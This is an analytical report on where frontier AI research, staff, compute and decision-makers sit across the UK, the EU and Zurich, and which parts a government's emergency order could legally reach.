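# Frontier AI research and compute in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and how much of it emergency law there could reach

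## What does it mean for AI research to be inside European jurisdiction?

Frontier AI research is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. American and Chinese companies do most of it, but some takes place in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the French developer Mistral AI is based in Paris, and American companies keep research offices in both cities. Europe also has data centres with AI chips, though they hold only a small share of the world's total. European governments therefore have some frontier research on their own soil, where their police and courts can act. How much of that research they could stop in an emergency, and how much would continue elsewhere, depends on where each part of the work is done and how far a state's authority extends beyond its border.

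Recent warnings have made this a practical question. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that the remarks drew on findings by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and progress was faster still among the strongest models released since then. These findings measure hacking skill, so they are only indirect evidence about automated research.

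The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Burnham the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham responded in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) by urging nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Straits Times reported that he wants a G20 agreement in 2027. A government that received a stronger warning before then and wanted to halt the research at once would have to rely on its own law.

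### Frontier AI and automated AI research

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes some definitions based on what a model can do and others based on the computation used to train it, and notes that some writers dismiss the term as hype. Governments tend to prefer computation thresholds because regulators can measure computation more easily than ability. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit instead defined a frontier model by capability, as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art.

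The choice of definition affects which European developers count as frontier developers. A developer in Paris whose best model trailed the leaders by eight months would fall outside a strict reading of the Seoul wording but inside the one-year margin. Under any of the capability definitions, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building them, so a model can drop out of the category as newer models surpass it.

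Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments or choose what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Researchers generate and rank ideas, then design experiments, mostly by writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run and monitor the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can do part or all of any stage. It might only propose hypotheses for a human to test, or teams of AI researchers might carry out the whole sequence. The definition covers safety research as well as research into making models more capable, so a government that halted all automated AI research would halt automated safety research too.

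GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the AI policy institute published in September 2026, cites Anthropic's report that by August AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The fear is that automating AI research could create a feedback loop. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI, but AI systems can run in many copies at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better AI systems. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They expect at least some acceleration, but think a shortage of compute or the usual difficulties of fitting AI into a research team could limit it.

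GovAI recommends, among other measures, that policymakers monitor high-stakes AI research experiments and build the option to shut them down. This is easiest for a government when the experiments run on its territory. Other governments first need to work out which parts of the research are within their reach.

### People, compute, weights and code, and a company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, lists the inputs to a leading AI system as data, specialised labour and large-scale computational resources. For questions of jurisdiction, it makes sense to group data with the research's other files and to add a fourth input, the company that directs the work, because a government can give orders to a company.

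People are the easiest to assign to a jurisdiction. A researcher is in one country at a time, and that country's police can reach them in person, though what the researcher types may take effect on another continent.

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips perform. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running a finished model, for instance when someone asks it to plan a trip. AI agents, which are models with tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer, also run by inference. Automated research uses compute both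 for the agents and for the experiments they launch, so a ban on large training runs alone would not stop the agents from running.

AI work can move to another country within an afternoon, although the chips it runs on are too bulky and need too much electricity to move that quickly. Some developers own their chips, but those who rent from a specialist provider may find another cluster abroad if they lose one. Developers can also spread a single computation over data centres in more than one country.

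Model weights, research code and training data are all files. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company can keep copies of these files in several countries, so seizing one copy does not necessarily deprive the company of anything. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall those copies.

The company that hires the researchers, pays for the chips and decides who may log in may have its headquarters far away, and the data centre may belong to someone else. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them still at the planning stage. They found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough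 because they rest on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024 and use money as a stand-in for computing capacity, and because the researchers could identify no operator for 36% of the value. Still, there is a fair chance that a large AI data centre outside the United States is run by an American company.

The four ingredients can be in different places. In one example, a researcher in London directs a group of AI agents running on a cluster in Texas. A cluster is a large set of chips wired together to work as one machine. The weights and the code are on the same cluster. The company that employs the researcher and owns the model has its headquarters in California. A newspaper might well describe this as British AI research, and in one sense it would be right.

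### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* (2019) describes jurisdiction as states' legal authority to set and enforce rules about acts, whether or not those acts take place on their territory. It distinguishes between making rules, applying them in court and enforcing them. Making and enforcing rules matter most here. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to declare conduct unlawful. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel people or seize things, for example by arresting a person, searching an office or switching off a machine. A state's rules can cover conduct abroad, but the state can normally enforce them only within its own borders.

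The classic statement of the difference comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for something he had done on a French ship in international waters unless a rule of international law allowed it. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule prohibited it. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which decided for Turkey in 1927.

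In its judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice limited states' power to enforce their laws abroad more strictly than their power to make laws about what happens there. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a permissive rule from custom or a treaty allows it. But international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people, property and acts abroad, except where particular prohibitions limit it. The case illustrates both rules, because Turkey applied its criminal law to an act outside its territory but arrested Demons only after he had come ashore in Constantinople.

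The generous half of the ruling is less widely accepted today. The judges had split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. According to an audio lecture from Oxford University Press, the generally accepted view now is that a state may extend its laws to an act abroad only if the act affects it in some way. Richardson and colleagues, writing about data centres, explain that a state can usually claim jurisdiction if the conduct takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, or if the person or company responsible is one of its nationals. A British statute against dangerous AI research in Texas might pass such a test if Parliament could show that the danger reached Britain, but someone would still have to enforce it.

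A state still may not enforce its law on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, however good its reason. In 1960 Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial. According to the Oxford University Press lecture, nobody can dispute Israel's interest in prosecuting him, but the seizure clearly infringed Argentina's sovereignty. The Schengen Convention contains one such permissive rule, which lets police from some EU countries chase a suspect across the border into a neighbouring state. No comparable rule lets a British or French officer enter a data centre in Texas and cut the power, so they would have to ask the American authorities to do it.

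The host country, the operator's home country and perhaps the users' country can therefore all have valid claims over the same data centre. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on the power to enforce the claim, existing agreements between states and whether the company cooperates.

### The EU, the EEA, the UK and Europe

"European" jurisdiction can refer to at least four areas. The European Union (EU) has 27 member states and a common legislature whose laws bind in all of them, although the officers who would enter a building are mostly national. The European Economic Area (EEA) joins the EU with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in a single market. EU market laws apply in those three countries once a joint committee has added them to the EEA agreement. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and belongs to neither. Parliament in London makes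 its law. A British emergency order has no force in Dublin or Calais, and an order from Brussels has none in London.

Norway is in the EEA but not in the EU. Switzerland is in neither, and deals with the EU through separate treaties.

The continent of Europe includes the EU countries, the UK and many other states, and has no government of its own. So a figure for data centre capacity "in Europe" may include sites in Norway or Switzerland that neither the British government nor the EU institutions could order to close in an emergency.

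### What an officer could reach

In the example of the London researcher, a British officer with the right legal power could reach the researcher, the laptop, the office and any money or property the company keeps in Britain. The officer could not reach the chips, the weights, the code or the executives in California. An officer from an EU country could reach nothing unless the company had a branch or property there.

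How much the British officer would achieve depends on how far the research is automated. If the agents only write code to the researcher's instructions, the work soon stops because nobody is telling them what to do next, at least until a colleague in California takes over. If the agents choose their own experiments, the researcher's absence may make little difference for days. Automation therefore moves the research, in effect, away from the country where the people are and towards the country where the chips are.

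The officer might act less directly by ordering the researcher to send the command that stops the agents. This would take place entirely in London and might work, but only while the researcher's login was active, and company managers in California could cancel the login as soon as they heard of the order.

If the cluster were in France instead of Texas, French officers could go to the building and shut the machines down, but the researcher in London and the company in California would be beyond their reach. The company could restart the agents in the United States if it had kept a copy of the weights and code there and had chips to spare.

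## Which frontier AI research is done in London?

London's largest AI laboratories are clustered around King's Cross station. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both taken large new offices nearby. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

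Office space is a poor measure of research, though, because a London office may be full of sales, policy and customer support staff. A halt to automated AI research would affect only the people who do or supervise that research, and the companies seldom publish how many of their London staff are researchers.

### How many people Google DeepMind has in Britain

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In February 2026, Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* put DeepMind's UK staff at around 2,000. A later estimate from the forecasting site FutureSearch is 1,000 to 2,000.

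The range is so wide partly because of how Alphabet, Google's parent company, organises its British business. According to FutureSearch, DeepMind Technologies Limited's accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average headcount, because other Alphabet companies employ the workforce directly. The accounts show only what those companies charged for staff, which was £1.01 billion in 2024. An emergency order addressed to DeepMind Technologies Limited might therefore go to a company that does not employ the researchers, so its drafters would need to name the right employer or cover the building and everyone in it.

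Google does not say how many of the 2,000 are researchers, or what share of DeepMind's researchers work in London. It is easier to estimate an upper limit for London's share of the wider industry. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. If all 2,000 of DeepMind's UK staff held such roles, they would make up just under a tenth of the people tracked. The true share must be smaller, since the 2,000 include managers and support staff, whom Zeki leaves out. Zeki may also have missed some researchers, which would lower London's share further if most of them work elsewhere.

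### What DeepMind's London staff work on

Some work on Gemini takes place in London, but there is no public list of which parts. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report from July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some went to Gemini projects and others to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion. Several well-known members of the AlphaFold team worked in London, so some researchers there have probably moved from biology to Gemini.

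Coding is the part of Gemini that matters most for automated AI research, because an AI system that writes good code can run many of the experiments itself. The leadership of Gemini's coding work has moved away from London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) says Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads a key AI coding effort, moved from the UK to California. Some of his engineers may still be in London.

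It is harder to say where DeepMind builds its agents. 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the lab's releases in the weeks before 2 December, including two Gemini 4 models, a service for running AI agents, speech tools and a system that generates interactive virtual worlds. The report credits all of them to DeepMind as a whole rather than to particular offices.

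The evidence of safety research in Britain is better. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) describes joint research between DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, including work on ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering. The partnership also includes an automated laboratory that DeepMind planned to open in Britain in 2026, where robots directed by Gemini would make and test hundreds of materials a day. The laboratory would study superconductors and other materials rather than AI, but a loosely worded emergency order could shut it down by mistake because its research is automated.

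### The change of leadership in August 2026

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in Mountain View, California, and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, Hassabis demanded and received more control after an image-generation failure in 2024, which concentrated power in London.

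This did not last long. In June 2025 Reuters (2025) saw a memo in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, as Google's chief AI architect. The memo said Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California. The Bloomberg report dates the move to 2026, but a later Reuters article also puts it in 2025.

On 5 August 2026 Google published memos from Pichai and Hassabis under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting directly to Pichai, but nobody took the title of chief executive. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead, had gone to OpenAI in June, so Kavukcuoglu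 was the only co-lead left.

A Google spokesperson told Cai of Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind (*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Five of Cai's sources said he had already overseen the development of Google's models for more than a year. So control of Gemini probably left London in 2025, and the August announcement made this formal.

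### Google's account and the rival account

Google presents the change as Hassabis's choice. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes the memos, in which Hassabis said he wanted "time and space" for big-picture projects and Pichai said the two had long been discussing such a role. Google's flagship model was late at the time, but Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that the company did not link the reshuffle to any delay. A spokesperson also disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

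Many people inside the lab saw the move differently. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them called the move a "small step" in a longer trend. According to the Bloomberg report, the move was meant to speed up decisions, which had suffered from having leaders on two continents while Google fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that people close to DeepMind suspect a falling-out at the top, in which Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The Next Web describes this as informed speculation.

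The two accounts disagree mainly about motive, and there is little evidence to settle that. Hassabis may well have both wanted to leave management and lost an argument. It is easier to judge where the power now lies. Google itself says that Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, has the final say, and the head of coding has moved there too. I find it hard to reconcile those facts with the claim that no power has shifted, even if most of the people Google calls DeepMind's leadership still live in London.

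### What stayed in London

The researchers mostly stayed. Three of Cai's sources said that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a meeting the day after the announcement that day-to-day work would not change. Several nontechnical teams now report to Google's management instead of DeepMind's, but they may not have changed offices. Google has opened a new London office, where Hassabis will work on vision and strategy. A spokesperson told Cai that he would have few direct reports.

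British law still governs these people's jobs. In May 2026 a group of London staff sought union recognition, prompted by a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

Whether DeepMind is "in" London depends on what a government wants from it. A government that wants to stop people working could reach up to 2,000 of them there, and losing them without warning would surely disrupt Gemini, since colleagues in California would have to take over unfamiliar work. To make Google stop developing Gemini, the British authorities could serve an order on Hassabis in person, but he no longer runs the project, and Kavukcuoglu could continue it with the staff in Mountain View.

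The same goes for decisions about automated AI research. One of Cai's sources said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had pushed the company to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human intervention. Brin holds no executive title. Any final decision to expand that work will be Kavukcuoglu's, and London managers could at most argue against it.

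### Anthropic

Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). It took office space for about 800 people. In June, Constantin described that as roughly four times the company's London headcount, so the headcount had not grown much since April.

Safety researchers therefore made up a little under a third of the office. The rest included commercial staff and perhaps other researchers, but Anthropic gave no breakdown. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, called London one of its "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US" in CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Her description does not establish that London leads any part of Claude's development. Anthropic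 (2026) lists its other European offices as Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich and Milan.

London may since have gained people who work on the models' abilities. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. All three had worked in London but may not have stayed there.

Because Anthropic's London office has so many safety researchers, a British halt could stop much of the company's safety work there while its main model development continued in the United States.

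### OpenAI

OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, it had around 200 staff there by April, across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. The new office will hold 544 people. OpenAI signed for it a week after pausing its main British data centre project.

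The subsidiary's accounts offer another way to estimate the number of research staff. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and puts its research and development costs at £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million a year earlier. Dividing those costs by the average staff cost of £2.3 million gives about 50 people. This estimate is crude, because researchers may cost more than the average employee and some of the money may have gone on other things. But it is in the same range as the 30 researchers OpenAI counted in February, especially if the 50 include some engineers.

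OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its London researchers than Anthropic does. It said they would "own key components" of frontier model development, and named work on data, evaluation, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and reliability. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* that the London team was already contributing to the GPT-5.2 model and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex is relevant to automated AI research for the same reason as Google's coding work.

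Responsibility for a component does not give the London office control of the model, however. If British officers closed the office, OpenAI could give the evaluation work to a team in San Francisco, though it might lose some time. The accounts also support this conclusion, because the subsidiary does its research for the American parent and charges the parent for it.

### Microsoft, Meta and the start-ups

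Microsoft and Meta are hiring AI researchers in Europe. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that the two companies' superintelligence teams were reducing DeepMind's share of the European market. Meta also has an office in the same part of London as DeepMind. These facts don't show how many people at either company do frontier research in London, or whether any do, since a researcher hired in Europe might work in Paris or Zurich.

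Ineffable Intelligence is the London start-up with the best claim to frontier ambitions. David Silver founded it in 2026 after nearly 13 years at DeepMind, where he led work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. That could pay for a lot of compute, but the company will not be a frontier developer until its models are among the most capable. It still matters to emergency planners because its management is in London, where a British order could reach the people who decide what it does.

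Other AI companies in the area have narrower aims. Synthesia makes AI-generated video and Wayve makes self-driving software. Cursor, an American company that sells coding tools, said in June that it would open a London headquarters over the summer. Its products could speed up AI research elsewhere, but a sales and support office would do little of that research.

### Movement of staff between the laboratories

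DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but its share had dropped to 18.6% by 2025–26. Mistral AI and Anthropic gained the most share. DeepMind's worldwide staff in these roles is still growing, with about two people hired for each one who leaves, down from about twelve in 2023.

In the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures are worldwide and do not separate out London staff who moved to another company's London office, as some probably did. Chen acknowledged that OpenAI had hired from DeepMind and said it would offer very competitive pay.

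An emergency order that named particular companies could therefore go out of date quickly. One that covered a type of work, whoever the employer was, would last longer, but officials would need to know who was doing that work, which has become harder to find out. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones, so outsiders now learn less about its research from published papers, and learn it later.

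### Staff and control by laboratory

The spring headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI are probably too low by now. Zeki estimates that since 2022 research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, although their London teams may not have grown as fast.

| Laboratory | Staff | Researchers | Work in London | Where the decision-makers are | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
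| Google DeepMind | About 2,000 in the UK (February 2026); a later estimate is 1,000 to 2,000 | No public figure | Some Gemini work, safety research, science | Mountain View for Gemini and major decisions; Hassabis works on strategy in London | Tech.eu, FutureSearch, Cai |
| Anthropic | Over 200 in London (April 2026); space for 800 | About 60 in safety; no figure for others | Safety research, commercial work | United States | Mobile World Live |
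| OpenAI | About 200 in London (April 2026); 544 places from 2027 | About 30 (February 2026) | Data, evaluation, alignment and reliability; contributions to Codex | San Francisco | Tech.eu, RTÉ |
| Microsoft AI | No public figure | No public figure | Hiring in Europe; frontier work in London unconfirmed | United States | Nolan |
| Meta | No public figure | No public figure | Hiring in Europe; frontier work in London unconfirmed | United States | Nolan, CDO Magazine |
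| Ineffable Intelligence | No public figure | No public figure | Probably reinforcement learning, the founder's field | London | Nolan |

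## Which frontier AI research is done in the EU, and which in Zurich?

Mistral AI, in Paris, is the only EU company that trains its own large general-purpose models in competition with the leading American and Chinese developers. Most other frontier research in the EU happens in branch offices of American companies. Several of those companies have also had research staff in Zurich, which is a few hours from Paris by train but outside the EU, the EEA and the UK.

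Mistral makes its main decisions in Europe, whereas the final decisions about Google DeepMind are now made in California. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in 2023 and still run it as chief executive, chief scientist and chief technology officer. A French order could therefore reach the people who direct the research as well as those who carry it out.

### Mistral's staff

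Mistral hired its first employee in June 2023 and its hundredth in September 2024, according to its own timeline. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe* reports that the company told an audience in Paris it employed 1,000 people and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue in 2026.

Most of those people are not researchers. In *How many employees does Mistral AI have?*, the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates that Mistral has 1,277 employees, with 39.2% in sales and marketing, 32.8% in engineering and 28% in finance and operations. The estimate is dated June 2026 but may be some months older. It has no separate category for research, so the researchers are presumably among the engineers, who would number about 420 worldwide.

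Two-thirds of Mistral's staff are in Western Europe. If its engineers are spread the same way, about 280 of them work there. The number could be higher, because research teams tend to stay near headquarters while sales staff go where the customers are. Some technical work happens elsewhere. The investor a16z lists a Mistral vacancy for a research engineer who could be based in Paris, Palo Alto or New York and would work on Forge, the service customers use to train their own versions of Mistral's models.

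Mistral's research team will probably grow. The company announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, partly to expand its frontier research and buy compute for training. Samsung Electronics led the round.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of its newest flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to the company's products, the previous flagship, Large 3, came out in December 2025, followed by two smaller general models, Small 4 in March 2026 and Medium 3.5 in April.

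Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each fragment of text. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, which rounds the number of chips to 4,000.

Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the chips averaged 25% to 40% of that speed for 60 days, the training run used roughly 1.2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total could be higher if Mistral used less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

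After the preview, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that David Silver's London start-up also works on. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) explains that the model attempts tasks whose results can be checked, such as repairing a program. According to Mistral, the extra weeks raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done by typing commands into a computer, from 28% to 41%. An emergency order that stopped only new training runs from scratch would not have stopped this stage.

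### How far Mistral is behind the frontier

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into an Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The best models with downloadable weights, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the released version of Large 4 scored 26 on a minor update of the index.

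Large 4 was therefore 32 points behind the October leader. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36, and Opus 5.5 scored 35 even at its low effort setting. The gap has since widened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, probably on the same version of the index.

*Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) gives the Large 4 preview 38 points and calls it the best model from outside the United States and China. That score is not comparable with the 26 because it comes from the previous version of the index, which used easier tests. Both versions put Large 4 behind several Chinese open models.

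Mistral makes a stronger claim about coding, which matters more for automated AI research. It calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, based on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes. Mistral reports a score of 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But when Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with its own software, a version of the DeepSeek model scored 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Mistral's lead over DeepSeek was only 0.4 percentage points, and it may depend on how the tester runs the model.

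Mistral also commissioned a comparison in which human graders chose between pieces of code without knowing which model had written them. The graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's, but chose Opus 5.5 over Large 4 for 78% of the prompts. So on coding, Mistral is at or near the level of the best open models and clearly behind the best closed ones.

Cybersecurity is the exception. Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, the highest score of any model. Mistral acknowledges that Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability.

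Mistral is therefore not a frontier developer under the Seoul wording. It might still fall within the one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues use, but a gap in index points is hard to convert into months. According to FrenchWeb, Large 4 does not yet match the best American systems but has improved enough to give Mistral hope of staying competitive.

### AI agents in Mistral's own research

It is unclear how much of Mistral's research is done by AI agents. Anthropic has published such a figure for itself, but Mistral's statements about agents mainly concern the products it sells, including Vibe, a family of agents for coding and other long tasks.

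There is some indirect evidence. Mistral trained Large 4 with the same reinforcement learning environment that it offers customers through Forge, and it very likely uses the coding agents it sells. But current open models are weak at research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether agents can carry out scientific work in a terminal, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the best open-weight model scored 13%. Most open models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. If Large 4 is typical of open models, Mistral can automate much less of its research with its own model than OpenAI can with GPT-6 Astra.

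Mistral could make up some of the difference by using American AI agents in its research. That would speed up its work, but Mistral would then depend on companies that could withdraw the service and on data centres that may be in the United States.

### Copies of Mistral's models outside France

A French order that stopped Mistral's research would not take its finished models out of use. The company published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, retrain it or use it as a research agent. Mistral also runs models for customers outside the EU. *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers have been able to choose between European and American data centres since August.

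Stopping the staff in Paris would still matter, because they know how to build the next model. A company that downloaded Large 4 would have the weights but not the training data, the unpublished methods or the team.

### Meta's Paris laboratory and Yann LeCun's company

Before 2023 the best-known AI laboratory in Paris belonged to Meta. The company opened it in 2015 as part of FAIR, its fundamental AI research group, and researchers there did much of the work on the first Llama language model. Lample and Lacroix co-wrote the Llama paper and left Meta to found Mistral.

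The laboratory has lost much of its importance for frontier models since then. In 2025 Meta put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and assigned work on its most advanced language models to a small group in Menlo Park, California. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division's FAIR, product and infrastructure teams, but none from the Menlo Park group.

The 600 figure covers the whole division, so it cannot be used to work out how many researchers Paris lost. FAIR survived, and its Paris researchers had been strong in computer vision and developed the DINO family of image models. The laboratory's size in late 2026 cannot be inferred from staff numbers before the cuts. A government also should not assume that closing it would interrupt Meta's main models.

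Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist, left Meta at the end of 2025. He had worked mainly in New York, so his departure did not itself remove a manager from Paris. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has its headquarters in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur, is chief executive. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

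AMI Labs works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, for instance when a robot pushes a cup. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, because text carries too little information about the physical world. His preferred method predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

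AMI Labs does serious research, but it does not meet a definition of frontier AI based on the most capable general-purpose models, so an order against frontier AI might not cover it. An order against all automated AI research would cover it if its researchers use agents to write code or run experiments. The company also has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, where some of its work could continue.

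### American laboratories' offices in EU cities

Google DeepMind has the clearest research presence of any American-owned laboratory in the EU. It set up its Paris team in 2018, and some researchers behind Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, have worked there. In February 2024 Google opened an AI centre in Paris for about 300 researchers and engineers. They came from several parts of the company, including YouTube and Chrome, so the number working on Gemini or Gemma was smaller.

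Anthropic's EU offices are in Dublin, Paris, Munich and Milan, and they seem to do mainly commercial work. The Irish subsidiary, based in Dublin, contracts with European customers. Anthropic presented the Paris and Munich offices, announced in November 2025, as a response to demand from French and German businesses. The Milan office probably has a similar role in Italy. Some engineers may work in these cities, but Anthropic does most of its European research in London and Zurich.

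OpenAI has had offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. Its Irish subsidiary provides ChatGPT to users in the EEA, and Brussels is the natural place for EU policy staff. The Paris and Munich offices mainly serve customers. OpenAI chose London as its largest research hub outside the United States, which also suggests that none of these offices has a large research team.

An order to close the Anthropic and OpenAI offices in the EU would therefore disrupt sales and customer support much more than research. The Irish subsidiaries could still matter to a government, because officials can serve an order on them inside the EU.

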